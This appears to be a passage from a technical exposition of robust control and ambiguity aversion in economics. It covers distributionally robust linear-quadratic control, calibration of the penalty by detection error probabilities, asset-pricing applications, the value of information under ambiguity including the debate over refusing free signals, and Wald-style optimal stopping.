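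The proof bounds the problem's worst-case cost from above and below using two easier problems. In the first, the controller may use only linear rules, and the opponent may choose from a larger set of distributions that restricts only their variances, so the worst-case cost is at least as high as in the original problem. In the second, the opponent may use only normal distributions, so the worst-case cost is no higher than in the original. The two easier problems have the same solution, which must therefore solve the original one.

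The algorithm alternates between updating the controller and updating its opponent. Given the noise variances, the controller solves an ordinary LQG problem with a Kalman filter. Given the controller's rule, the opponent inflates each variance using a formula with one unknown. Each player moves only part of the way towards its best reply, which prevents cycling, and the gap between them shrinks exponentially. Unlike Hansen and Sargent's agent, this controller runs its filter under the worst-case model. Its beliefs are consistent because the opponent sets its distributions in advance.

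In 5,000 simulations with noise distributions drawn at random from within the limits, the robust rule had an average cost of 0.629, about 5 per cent below the standard LQG rule's 0.659. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation across runs, which was more than 0.7.

Fochesato and colleagues found a much larger difference between the robust and standard rules when the error was in the dynamics rather than the noise. For this case they let the entropy limit grow with the size of the state and the action, and solved the problem approximately. In 50-period simulations with the wrong dynamics, the standard rule failed to stabilize the system, while the cost of the robust rule barely changed. When the approximating model was correct, the robust rule had a slightly higher cost than the standard one. A third rule, with one entropy limit for the whole horizon, performed poorly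 because its opponent could use most of the allowed entropy on a few dates. A modeller who chooses a limit over a penalty should therefore set a separate limit for each date.

These results are for problems with a fixed end. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) covers problems that go on forever, in which the controller minimises its average cost. The best rule is again linear, and neither it nor the normal distribution that the opponent chooses changes over time. If the modeller measures the distance between distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other (the 2-Wasserstein distance), the results also hold when the approximating model's noise comes from the wider elliptical family, which includes distributions with fatter tails than the normal.

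## Setting the size of the penalty

The calculations so far took θ as given. θ is hard to set by intuition because it has the same units as the payoff, so a θ of 1 makes the agent very cautious about a bet of 1 but barely affects a bet of 0.01. Economists therefore often judge a penalty by the worst-case model it produces. θ is too small if the agent is guarding against a model it could easily have ruled out from its past data.

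### Detection error probabilities

A detection error probability is the chance that a statistical test on a given sample picks the wrong one of two models, in this case the approximating model and the worst-case model. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, describe how to compute it:

1. Pick a θ, solve the agent's problem with one of the recursions described earlier, and record the worst-case model that comes with the solution.
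2. Simulate many samples from the approximating model, each as long as the agent's actual record. Count how often the worst-case model gives the sample a higher likelihood than the approximating model does.
3. Simulate samples from the worst-case model and count how often the approximating model has the higher likelihood.
4. Average the two frequencies.
5. Repeat for other values of θ, and keep one at which the average is still plausibly high, such as 0.2.

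When θ is infinite, the two models are identical and the average error probability is 0.5, so the test does no better than a coin toss. The average falls towards zero as θ falls. If part of the state is hidden, the modeller computes each likelihood with a filter, multiplying the probabilities of each signal under the model, given the signals before it.

The ticket in the two-regime example pays +1 if the next signal is "up" and −1 if it is "down". With θ1 = 1, the worst-case probability of "up" in Good was 0.24 instead of 0.7. If the agent has ten signals from dates that it later learned were in the Good regime, a test between 0.24 and 0.7 is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, so even this short record makes θ1 = 1 hard to defend. With θ1 = 5, the worst-case probability is 0.61, and a test between 0.61 and 0.7 is still wrong about 17 per cent of the time after 100 signals. At a belief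 of 0.8 in Good, with no doubt about that belief, the ticket is worth 0.154 with θ1 = 5, compared with −0.196 with θ1 = 1 and 0.24 with full trust.

### A Gaussian case

If the shocks are normal, the modeller can often skip the simulations. Suppose the value of the agent's plan is a constant plus κσε, where ε is a standard normal shock, σ is the volatility and κ is the effect of one unit of σε on value. As with the normal filtered belief earlier, the exponential tilt keeps the distribution normal with the same variance but moves its mean, here from 0 to −κσ/θ. The size of this shift in standard deviations is w = κσ/θ.

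For one observation, the log likelihood ratio of the approximating model to the worst-case model is wε + w²/2. Over T independent observations from the approximating model, the sum of these ratios has mean Tw²/2 and standard deviation w√T. The test errs when the sum is negative, which has probability

Φ(−w√T/2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. By symmetry, the error is the same when the worst-case model generates the data.

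| Shift w | 100 observations | 200 observations | 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If κσ = 1, a θ of 10 gives a shift w of 0.1. A statistician with 100 observations would misjudge whether the shift is present 31 per cent of the time, and one with 400 would do so 16 per cent of the time. The same θ therefore represents a more extreme doubt in a longer sample. To keep the error rate at 20 per cent, the modeller needs w = 1.68/√T, so θ has to double whenever the sample quadruples.

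Taken literally, this means that an agent should become less cautious as it collects more data, but most models keep θ constant. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, defend a constant θ by arguing that their agent discounts the future. Evidence against the models it fears would arrive so slowly that it accepts its doubts as permanent.

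The loading κ matters as much as the sample size. In *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, Okubo (2018) derives the formula for Tallarini's two models of consumption. If log consumption follows a random walk, a shock lasts forever and κ = 1/(1 − β). If consumption returns to a trend, and a fraction ρ of each deviation remains in the next quarter, κ = 1/(1 − ρβ), which is smaller. With β = 0.995, σ = 0.005 and ρ = 0.98, κσ is 1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. The table gives Okubo's results for 235 quarters of US data.

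| Model of consumption | θ | Shift w | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 4.1 | 0.245 | 0.030 |
| Return to a trend | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.028 |

A θ one-fifth as large represents almost the same doubt, because a shock that fades has smaller consequences. Okubo takes the preference parameters from Barillas, Hansen and Sargent's study of Tallarini's puzzle. Their θ for the trend model corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 250, well above Tallarini's 75. The second error probability is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.049.

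### The price of uncertainty

Investors who doubt their model demand an extra reward per unit of risk, which economists call the market price of uncertainty. When the shift is small, this price is close to w. Anderson and colleagues show that the price moves closely with the detection error because the same distortion of the shocks determines both. In their three continuous-time models, a given detection error corresponded to almost the same price, although the θ that produced it differed from model to model. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent likewise found that equal detection errors give virtually identical asset prices in Tallarini's two models.

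American asset prices imply a reward of about 0.25 per unit of risk each quarter, and the risk in aggregate consumption explains only a small part of it. Over 200 quarters, a detection error probability of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of 0.12. Doubt of that size would account for nearly half of the reward. Accounting for all of it would require a shift of 0.25, which lowers the detection error probability to 0.04.

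### Hidden components of income

Hansen, Sargent and Wang asked whether hiding the state raises the market price of model uncertainty. They studied a household that divides its income between consumption and capital. Income has two components, one almost permanent and one that fades faster. In an earlier model by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, the household saw both components, but here it sees only their total and estimates each one with a Kalman filter. They kept the earlier model's parameter estimates, which came from American consumption and investment data for 1970 to 1996.

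These data cannot determine θ, because for any θ within a certain range, some lower discount factor β leaves every consumption and investment choice unchanged. Asset prices do depend on θ, so Hansen and colleagues compared the two versions of the economy using detection errors computed from 20,000 simulations. The table shows their results for one setting of the household's preferences. The values of θ are large because of the units of this model's utility.

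| Components of income | θ | Detection error | Price of uncertainty, one quarter | Price of uncertainty, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 13,333 | 0.258 | 0.119 | 0.241 |
| Hidden | 13,333 | 0.148 | 0.119 | 0.389 |
| Hidden | 20,000 | 0.247 | 0.079 | 0.254 |

With θ unchanged, hiding the components from the household raises the four-quarter price by more than half. It also makes the worst-case model much easier to detect, because the opponent can now distort the household's estimate of the components as well as the shocks. Once θ rises enough to bring the detection error back to about 0.25, the four-quarter price is almost the same as when the household saw everything, and the one-quarter price is lower.

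Hansen and colleagues had expected filtering to raise the price of uncertainty, and they doubted their own result. Their test compares only two models at a time. The worst case with hidden components comes from a richer family of possible errors, and an imaginary statistician who had to search that whole family would find detection harder. A fair comparison might then allow a lower θ, and so a higher price, when components are hidden. They did not compute such a test, so this remains a conjecture, but the method does lack a rule for how many alternatives the statistician should consider. Anderson and colleagues also call the test "too simple" in some ways. It assumes the two models are equally likely beforehand, weights both mistakes equally, and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data.

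### Two models of growth that fit equally well

Hansen and Sargent (2010) used detection errors to set the penalties for the consumer described earlier, who cannot tell which of two models of American consumption growth is right. In each model, growth has a hidden component that decays over time, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.468 per cent a quarter.

| | Persistent model | Short-lived model |
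|---|---|---|
| Share of the hidden component that survives each quarter | 0.99 | 0.4993 |
| Standard deviation of new shocks to it | 0.075 per cent | 0.231 per cent |
| Time for half of a shock to fade | About 17 years | One quarter |

A consumer who gives each model a probability of 0.5 in 1948 is back at 0.5 at the end of 2009, because Hansen and Sargent chose the two models to have the same likelihood. They fixed the persistence at 0.99 and then found a second set of parameters that fits equally well. With the noise held at the same level, the best-fitting persistence is 0.83, which lies between the two extremes.

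They first treated the hidden component as visible and chose the penalty θ1 that gave an average detection error of 0.4 across the two models, which was 1/θ1 = 7. They then held θ1 fixed and lowered the second penalty, θ2, until the overall error was 0.2, which gave 1/θ2 = 0.64.

T2 tilts the consumer's belief towards the persistent model, which has the lower utility. Throughout the sample, the part of the utility gap that does not depend on recent growth was between 7.25 and 7.46. At 1/θ2 = 0.64, that part alone would raise the probability of the persistent model from 0.5 to about 0.99.

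After several weak quarters, the persistent model forecasts many more, so its utility falls further below the other model's and the tilt towards it grows. After several strong quarters, it forecasts continued strength, which narrows the gap and weakens the tilt. The consumer therefore behaves as though low growth will persist and high growth will not. Hansen and Sargent (2020) obtained the same pattern in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, using a different model of an investor's preferences.

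Different pairs of θ1 and θ2 can give the same overall error of 0.2. Hansen and Sargent also tried an infinite θ1, so that the consumer trusted the dynamics, and lowered θ2 until the error was again 0.2, at 1/θ2 = 1.72. With the first pair of penalties, the contribution of doubt to the price of risk is sometimes negative, meaning that the consumer sometimes fears good news about consumption. With the second pair, it is positive throughout the sample. A modeller who reports only the error level therefore omits a choice that can change the sign of the result.

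### Matching asset returns directly

Ju and Miao (2012), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, choose the strength of doubt that reproduces average returns, and do not use a detection test. The figures are from the 2009 working version of their paper. Annual consumption growth, estimated from American data for 1890 to 1994, averages 2.251 per cent in a good regime and −6.785 per cent in a bad one. The economy spends about 96 per cent of the time in the good regime. The investor cannot see the regime and infers it from consumption by Bayes' rule.

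Ju and Miao use a form of smooth ambiguity with separate parameters for risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to shift consumption over time. They set risk aversion at 2 and the elasticity at 1.5. They then choose a discount factor of 0.975 and an ambiguity aversion of 8.864 to match the average riskless rate and the average equity premium, which is the extra return on shares. An investor with an ambiguity aversion of 2, equal to risk aversion, would be neutral towards ambiguity.

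| | Data, 1891–1993 | Model | Used to set the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average riskless rate | 2.66% | 2.66% | Yes |
| Average equity premium | 5.75% | 5.75% | Yes |
| Volatility of the equity premium | 19.02% | 18.26% | No |
| Volatility of the riskless rate | 5.13% | 1.16% | No |

The model closely matches the volatility of the equity premium, which is evidence for it because Ju and Miao did not target that volatility. Its failure to match the volatility of the riskless rate may matter less, since surprise inflation probably caused much of that volatility in the historical data. The equity premium also rises in bad times in the model. Returns over long horizons are less predictable in the model than in the historical data.

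Almost all of the improvement comes from ambiguity aversion. With the same risk aversion but no ambiguity aversion, the model gives a premium of only about 1 per cent. Bayesian learning about the hidden regime changes the average return on shares and the riskless rate by about 0.01 percentage points each.

Ju and Miao used Ellsberg's urns to check whether 8.864 is a reasonable value. An investor with this parameter who can win a prize worth 1 per cent of their wealth would give up 1.7 per cent of the expected prize to avoid the urn with an unknown mix of balls. People in experiments typically give up 10 to 20 per cent, so the parameter looks modest. But the comparison depends heavily on the stakes, because by the same formula the investor would give up about 16 per cent if the prize were worth 10 per cent of their wealth.

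A detection test would be difficult to apply here. Unless the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is exactly 1, the adjustment for ambiguity in Ju and Miao's asset prices is not a change of probabilities, so it does not define a worst-case model to test. Collard, Mukerji and colleagues (2018), in *Ambiguity and the historical equity premium*, reduce the risk of fitting by hindsight in another way, by choosing ambiguity aversion to match only the average riskless rate. This leaves the equity premium as a test of the model.

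### Choosing an error level and carrying it over

No statistical principle determines which detection error is acceptable. Over 200 quarters, an error of 0.2 allows a shift of 0.12, an error of 0.1 allows 0.18 and an error of 0.05 allows 0.23, so the price of uncertainty can nearly double within the range of errors that many modellers would accept. The published calibrations differ by even more. Hansen and Sargent used 0.2 in 2010, while the values Okubo recomputed are close to 0.03. A modeller who already knows the premium to be explained can choose the error level that delivers it, which makes the exercise a weak test.

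A high detection error also means only that the data have not ruled a model out, not that the model is likely. Two models can be equally hard to detect even though an economist would find one much more plausible on other grounds.

It is also unclear what the modeller should keep constant when the agent faces a new problem. Suppose a θ gives a shift of 0.1 in one problem, and in the next problem value is three times as sensitive to the shock. The same θ now gives a shift of 0.3, which a test on 100 observations would misjudge only 7 per cent of the time, down from 31 per cent. A modeller who interprets θ as doubt would triple it to keep the error level the same. The near-identical prices in Tallarini's two models make this convenient, but they are a property of the calculations and do not show that a person who faces two different problems tolerates the same error in both.

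Changing the length of a period can require a new penalty, as Hansen and Miao's adjustment of θ2 showed. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection calculations to work out how to adjust the entropy from hidden states as the periods shrink.

A modeller can at least check whether the choice of error level affects the decision. In the ticket example with 100 signals, θ1 = 5 gives an error of about 0.17 and a value of 0.154, while θ1 = 3 gives an error of about 0.05 and a value of 0.094. An agent offered the ticket for 0.05 should buy it in either case. At a price of 0.12, the agent should buy it if θ1 = 5 but not if θ1 = 3, so the decision depends on the convention used to set the error level.

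## Computing what a signal is worth

An agent that doubts its model values a signal as a trusting agent does, by comparing its plans with and without the signal, but it uses the entropic formula to value those plans. Doubt can make a signal worth less or more than it is to a trusting agent, and can even make its value negative. The calculations below use the two-regime example with a fixed regime, no discounting and a single choice after the signal. The signal is free, takes no time and does not depend on the agent's actions.

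The value with the signal comes from Hansen and Sargent's belief-only recursion, with no payoff at the date when the signal arrives. Write W(s) for the entropic value, under θ2, of the agent's best action after reading s, κ(s|z) for the probability of that reading in regime z, and p_z for the agent's belief before the signal. Applying T1 and then T2 gives

−θ2 ln Σ_z p_z [Σ_s κ(s|z) exp(−W(s)/θ1)]^(θ1/θ2).

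The signal is worth this amount minus the value of the agent's best action without it.

### Signals and the cutoff

When θ1 = θ2 = 1, the agent takes the risky action only if its belief in Good is at least 0.731. At p = 0.5, an "up" signal raises the belief only to 0.7, so the agent takes the safe action whatever the signal. The signal is therefore worth 0 to it, compared with 0.2 to a trusting agent.

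At p = 0.8, by contrast, only the doubting agent benefits from the signal. An "up" raises the belief to 0.903 and a "down" lowers it to 0.632. The trusting agent takes the risky action in both cases, so the signal is worth nothing to it. The doubting agent switches to the safe action after "down". Its value is 0.289 with the signal and 0.177 without it, so the signal is worth 0.112. Taking the risky action only after "up" lowers the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, but it cuts the chance of losing 1 from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

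The signal has value only if one reading puts the belief above the agent's cutoff and the other puts it below. Each reading moves the log odds by 0.847. The doubting agent's cutoff is 1 in log odds, so the signal has value for it when p is between 0.538 and 0.864. For a trusting agent, the range is 0.3 to 0.7.

| Belief in Good | Worth to a trusting agent | Worth with θ1 = θ2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 |
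| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.169 |
| 0.731 | 0 | 0.204 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

More doubt therefore does not steadily raise or lower the value of a signal. At p = 0.8, the signal is worthless when θ is above about 1.86, because the agent takes the risky action anyway. It is also worthless when θ is below about 0.45, because the agent refuses the risky action even after "up".

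Doubt also changes how the value builds up over several signals. At p = 0.5, a trusting agent gains 0.2 from one signal and nothing more from a second. The doubting agent gains nothing from one signal but 0.081 from two, because two "ups" raise its belief to 0.845. A modeller who values signals one at a time would wrongly conclude that they are worth nothing to this agent.

### Why equal penalties preserve Blackwell's result

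With equal penalties, the agent can use the same kind of table as in the proof of Good's theorem. Each entry is now exp(−u/θ), where u is the payoff, times the joint probability of the regime and the reading, so smaller entries are better. At p = 0.8 and θ = 1, the entries are as follows.

| | "up" | "down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0.369 | 0.469 | 0.838 |
| Safe action | 0.620 | 0.380 | 1 |
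| Lowest entry in the column | 0.369 | 0.380 | 0.749 |

As in that proof, choosing column by column never lowers the total. The 0.289 found above is −ln 0.749. The agent makes the same choices as a trusting agent with the utility function −exp(−u/θ), so a free signal never hurts it and Blackwell's ranking of signals holds. At p = 0.5, for example, a signal that is right with probability 0.8 is worth 0.084, and one that is always right is worth 0.380.

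### A free signal with a negative value

Now let p = 0.95 and θ2 = 1. Without the signal, the risky action is worth 0.723. With it, the agent takes the risky action after either reading, so its payoff in each regime is the same as without the signal. W is 0.868 at the belief after "up" and 0.470 at the belief after "down". In the next table, only θ1, the penalty that governs doubt about the signal, varies.

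| θ1 | Value of the future in Good | Value of the future in Bad | Value with the signal | Worth of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.749 | 0.589 | 0.740 | +0.017 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.574 | 0.723 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.560 | 0.704 | −0.018 |

A signal that changes no action cannot have a positive value if θ1 is smaller than θ2, or a negative value if θ1 is larger. Let X = exp(−W/θ2). With equal penalties, the formula averages X over the two readings in each regime, which gives the same value as having no signal. With unequal penalties, it averages X raised to the power θ2/θ1, then raises the result to the power θ1/θ2. When θ1 = 0.5 this is a root mean square, which is never below the ordinary average. A larger X means a lower value, so the signal cannot raise the value in this case.

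When the agent expects no signal, it is uncertain only about the regime, and it penalises that uncertainty through θ2. When it expects a signal, part of that uncertainty becomes uncertainty about what the signal will show, which it penalises through θ1. The agent gains from this change if it trusts the signal's probabilities more than its own belief, and loses if it trusts them less.

A signal can have a negative value even when it would change the agent's action. At p = 0.86, with θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = 1, the agent would switch to the safe action after "down", but it would still give up as much as 0.04 to avoid hearing the signal.

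### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Jian Li supplies the general theory. Li (2015), in *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity*, splits the value of information into two parts. The instrumental value comes from being able to fit the action to the news, and is never negative. The intrinsic value is the change in the agent's best result when it expects the news but has to choose one action regardless of it. Applied to the example with θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = 1, the split is:

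| Belief in Good | Instrumental value | Intrinsic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.86 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Li's agent ranks combinations of a plan and a type of advance news. It values a plan by working backwards, finding the plan's value after each piece of news, then combining these values. Li does not assume reduction, the principle that only final outcomes and their probabilities matter, not the stages in which uncertainty resolves. An agent is averse to partial information if, for any fixed plan, it would rather learn everything at the end than receive part of the news earlier.

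Li's illustration uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent with max-min preferences considers every proportion possible. It values a $1 bet on "green or yellow" at $0.67, because the chance of winning is two thirds. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, green may have a probability of zero, so the bet is worth nothing. If it is yellow, the bet is worth $1, but yellow may also have a probability of zero. Working backwards, the agent values the bet at $0. The value falls because only the combined probability of green and yellow is known, and the signal separates the two colors.

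Li calls the underlying property event complementarity. An agent has it if replacing a plan's uncertain payoffs within an event by their sure equivalent, given that event, never makes the plan better. Li proves that an agent is averse to partial information exactly when it has this property. What this implies depends on the model of ambiguity:

- Max-min agents are always averse to partial information, at least weakly. They are strictly averse for some plan whenever their set of priors is not rectangular with respect to the news.
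- Agents with multiplier preferences and a single θ are neutral, which agrees with the zero in the middle row of the earlier table.
- Agents with variational preferences can go either way. The opponent has more freedom when news arrives in stages, but it may also have to pay its penalty more than once.
- Smooth ambiguity gives no general rule. If the urn holds either 20 or 40 green balls, with equal probability, and φ is the logarithm, news about yellow lowers the value of a bet on red from 0.333 to 0.324 and raises that of a bet on green from 0.314 to 0.324.

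Li also shows that free information cannot hurt if one of the agent's best actions without it has a payoff that the information would fully reveal. A safe action always meets this condition. In the two-regime example, the signal can therefore have a negative value only when the agent would otherwise take the risky action.

### Ranking signals under ambiguity

Blackwell's ranking still holds under ambiguity if the agent can commit to a plan. Li and Zhou (2016), in *Blackwell's informativeness ranking with uncertainty-averse preferences*, prove that, under commitment and reduction, one signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense exactly when every agent in a broad class values the first at least as highly as the second. The class includes most ambiguity-averse preferences in common use. Boğaçhan Çelen had earlier extended Blackwell's theorem to max-min agents.

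The two-regime example shows why commitment is enough. Before the signal arrives, the agent chooses a complete plan, which has one expected payoff in Good and one in Bad. The plan "risky after up, safe after down" gives 0.7 in Good and −0.3 in Bad with the 0.7 signal, and 0.8 and −0.2 with a 0.8 signal. The better signal gives more in both regimes, so the agent prefers that signal however much it doubts its belief about the regime. More generally, an agent with the better signal can add noise to it and reproduce any plan available with the worse one. The agent can also commit to ignoring the signal, so under commitment free information never has a negative value.

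The ranking is less complete when a signal's accuracy is ambiguous. Agents can disagree about whether a signal that is right with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than the 0.7 signal, because some believe the probability is 0.8 and others believe it is 0.6. Whatever they believe, the ambiguous signal is no better than one known to be right with probability 0.8.

### Signals that widen beliefs

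An agent with a set of priors can become less sure of the regime whichever value the signal takes. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose the agent knows that Good has probability 0.5, but knows only that the signal is right with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If it updates every model in its set by Bayes' rule, its belief in Good widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.3 to 0.7, whether the signal is "up" or "down".

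Dilation can make such an agent refuse free information. Suppose the risky action pays +1.5 in Good and −1 in Bad, so that its expected payoff before any signal is 0.25. After either reading, a max-min agent uses the lowest belief, 0.3, and values the action at 0.45 − 0.7 = −0.25, so it chooses the safe action and gets 0. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.25 not to hear the signal. No single model in its set justifies the safe action after both readings, because to reach a belief of 0.3 the agent must assume that the signal is right 30 per cent of the time if it reads "up" and 70 per cent of the time if it reads "down".

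Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets would also remove this conflict, but only by including a model that gives Good a prior probability of 0.3, even though the agent knew it was 0.5. An agent with multiplier preferences avoids dilation because it updates a single belief with a single accuracy.

### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat such refusals as a reason to reject the whole approach. They argue that anyone who counts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also count aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs as rational, which "most economists would consider absurd or irrational".

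Their example uses the same kind of urn as Li's, described here in Li's colours. A max-min agent can win $10 by betting on "green or yellow" or on "red or yellow". The worst-case expected winnings are $6.67 and $3.33 respectively, so it prefers "green or yellow". Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent wins with either bet. If it is not, the agent must choose between red and green. The probability of red is now at least one third, while the probability of green may be zero, so the agent chooses red. This amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which it ranked lower. An agent that foresees this prefers to choose without the information.

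Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent gives up information to keep control of its decision, not to avoid information as such. If it decides without news, it can carry out the plan it now prefers. If it waits for news, its later self will decide using updated preferences that its present self does not share. An agent that plans around its own later choices is called sophisticated, and it may reasonably choose not to wait.

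Siniscalchi supports this by changing the payoffs so that the information is useful. The agent now chooses between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on green, and if it waits, it can choose after learning whether the ball is yellow. Without the information, its best bet is "red or yellow", worth $3.33 in the worst case. With the information and the power to commit, it can plan to bet on green if the ball is not yellow and on "red or yellow" if it is. This plan wins if the ball is green or yellow, so it is worth $6.67. Without the power to commit, the agent will bet on "red or yellow" whatever it learns, which is worth $3.33. The information is therefore worth $3.33 with commitment and nothing without it.

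According to Siniscalchi, a theory that uses the ordinary reduction of plans to outcomes can have only two of three properties: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, choices that ignore what might have happened in other branches, and later choices that agree with earlier plans. Epstein and Schneider restrict attitudes to ambiguity, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let choices depend on other branches, and Siniscalchi gives up the agreement between plans and later choices. He considers the choice among these a matter of taste, and argues that Al-Najjar and Weinstein present their own taste as a principle of rationality.

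The disagreement is about whether the agent's later preferences are a fixed fact. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is outside the smoker's control, but they argue that a model of ambiguity is a tool its user can revise. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had its chance to revise, and that what remains after reflection is what it prefers. His reply works for a person with settled preferences, but it is weaker for someone designing a decision rule, such as a central bank. The designer can write its response to each signal into the rule beforehand, so it has no need to refuse a free signal.

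The defence also does not cover the case of p = 0.95 with θ1 = 0.5. The agent takes the risky action with or without the signal, so it has no later choice to guard against, yet it still values the signal at −0.018. Siniscalchi accepts that an agent dislikes information if it can commit to a plan and still prefers that plan without the information. The dislike comes from the missing reduction principle. Because the signal does not affect the payoffs, a modeller who cares only about final outcomes should treat both the −0.018 and the +0.017 as products of the recursion, and should not pay to get or avoid the signal because of them. Setting the penalties equal or valuing complete plans in advance removes both values.

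Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, rejects a premise that both sides share. Hill argues that plans and later choices need to agree only in the situations the agent itself plans for, which are defined by what the agent will know, not by events in the urn. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences may expect to learn that the ball is yellow, to learn that it is not, or to learn nothing. Its plan then covers all three, so the argument that it must contradict itself in one of them fails.

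Hill shows that if the agent expects to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow, consistency requires its set of priors to be rectangular. Accepting an offer of information therefore changes the agent's beliefs before any news arrives, much as a worker's choice of effort changes the odds of a bonus. In Hill's view, the usual argument for information aversion fails because it evaluates both options with the beliefs the agent would hold if it refused.

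Hill proves that, for a consistent agent, the offered information has a non-negative value in every decision problem exactly when the set of priors after accepting lies inside the set after refusing. This condition holds whenever accepting doesn't make the agent lose other information it expected to receive. Otherwise, refusing can make sense. For example, Hill imagines a manager who has a spy on a competitor's board and expects to learn the competitor's plans for one market. The manager might reasonably refuse an offer of the competitor's plans for a second market if accepting would expose the spy.

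In the urn example, an agent can meet Hill's condition only by giving up all its ambiguity when it accepts the offer. A rectangular set combines every chance of yellow that it contains with every chance of green given "not yellow". If either chance took two different values, the chance of red would vary, but it is known to be one third. The only rectangular sets inside the original one therefore contain a single distribution. Hill notes that a single distribution always satisfies the condition, but he leaves open how an agent should revise its beliefs when it accepts. He shows that ambiguity need not lead to information aversion, but not that agents who dislike ambiguity will in fact avoid that aversion.

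### Evidence on how people treat information

People do turn down free information. Li cites a study of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, in which 40 per cent declined the results of a genetic test. The reasons they gave included worries about insurance, the test's accuracy and their own emotional reaction, so ambiguity is at most part of the explanation. Li also cites an investment experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues, in which people who had committed to a portfolio were less willing to take risks if they would receive more frequent feedback. The feedback could not help them choose, so this is closer to a test of intrinsic value, but the experiment involved known risks rather than ambiguity.

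Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiments bear more directly on the models with two penalties. Li reports that Halevy found many people who valued a lottery over lotteries differently from the equivalent single lottery, and that these people also tended to be averse to ambiguity. This supports dropping the reduction principle when describing how people behave, but not when recommending how they should behave.

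In *Shunning Uncertainty*, Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser (2013) had participants bet on the colours of poker chips drawn from bags. A person who bets repeatedly on a bag with an unknown mix can learn which colour is more common, an advantage that a bag with a known mix does not offer. Participants often overlooked this chance to learn.

In a simple version of such a choice, no degree of doubt justifies overlooking the value of learning. Suppose a person bets on two draws from the same bag, with each chip put back after it is drawn. The person chooses the first colour by tossing a coin, which wins half the time whatever the mix, and then bets on the colour that came up first. If a fraction r of the chips is red, the second bet wins with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.58 when r is 0.7 or 0.3 and is never below 0.5. The unknown bag is therefore at least as good as an evenly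 mixed one for every possible mix, so even a max-min agent that can commit to this plan has no reason to avoid it. People who avoid it are more likely to have missed the value of learning than to have judged it negative, but an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which happened.

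## Deciding when to stop observing

The signals valued so far were free. If each one has a cost, the agent must also decide how many to observe before it acts. Abraham Wald posed this problem in the 1940s for statisticians who test a hypothesis on observations that arrive one at a time. In his problem, the hidden state is fixed and the final choice cannot be reversed.

### The trusting agent's two thresholds

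In the two-regime example, suppose each signal costs 0.02. The agent starts at a belief of 0.5, and when it stops, it must choose permanently between the risky and the safe action. One simple plan is to stop as soon as the numbers of up and down signals differ by n.

| n | Belief on stopping | Expected payoff before costs | Average number of signals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.180 |
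| 2 | 0.155 or 0.845 | 0.345 | 3.4 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.073 or 0.927 | 0.427 | 6.4 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.033 or 0.967 | 0.467 | 9.3 | 0.280 |

The best plan is to observe until the belief reaches 0.073 or 0.927. For an agent that trusts its model, the best rule always has this form, with one threshold for each action and further observation while the belief lies between them. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick derived this result from utility maximisation in 1949. A higher cost per signal brings the thresholds closer together. At a cost of 0.08, the agent observes one signal and acts on it, and above 0.2 it observes none.

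### Ambiguity with consistent plans

Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, give the agent a range of prior beliefs and let it maximise its worst-case payoff. The signal arrives continuously as

Z_t = θt + σB_t,

where θ is a fixed number that takes one of two known values, B_t is Brownian motion (the continuous-time version of a random walk) and σ is the size of the noise. Observation costs c per unit of time. The agent knows how the signal works and is unsure only how likely each value of θ is.

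Epstein and Ji enlarge the set of models, as with the rectangular sets described earlier, to avoid the plan reversals that come from updating each prior separately. At each instant, the opponent may forecast the signal's next movement using any updated belief in the current range, regardless of which one it used before.

The opponent always forecasts with the belief that gives the least weight to the value of θ the evidence currently favours. Because this belief changes when the evidence comes to favour the other value, the worst model in the enlarged set corresponds to no single prior. The agent therefore expects the signal to be less revealing than a Bayesian with any one prior in the range would.

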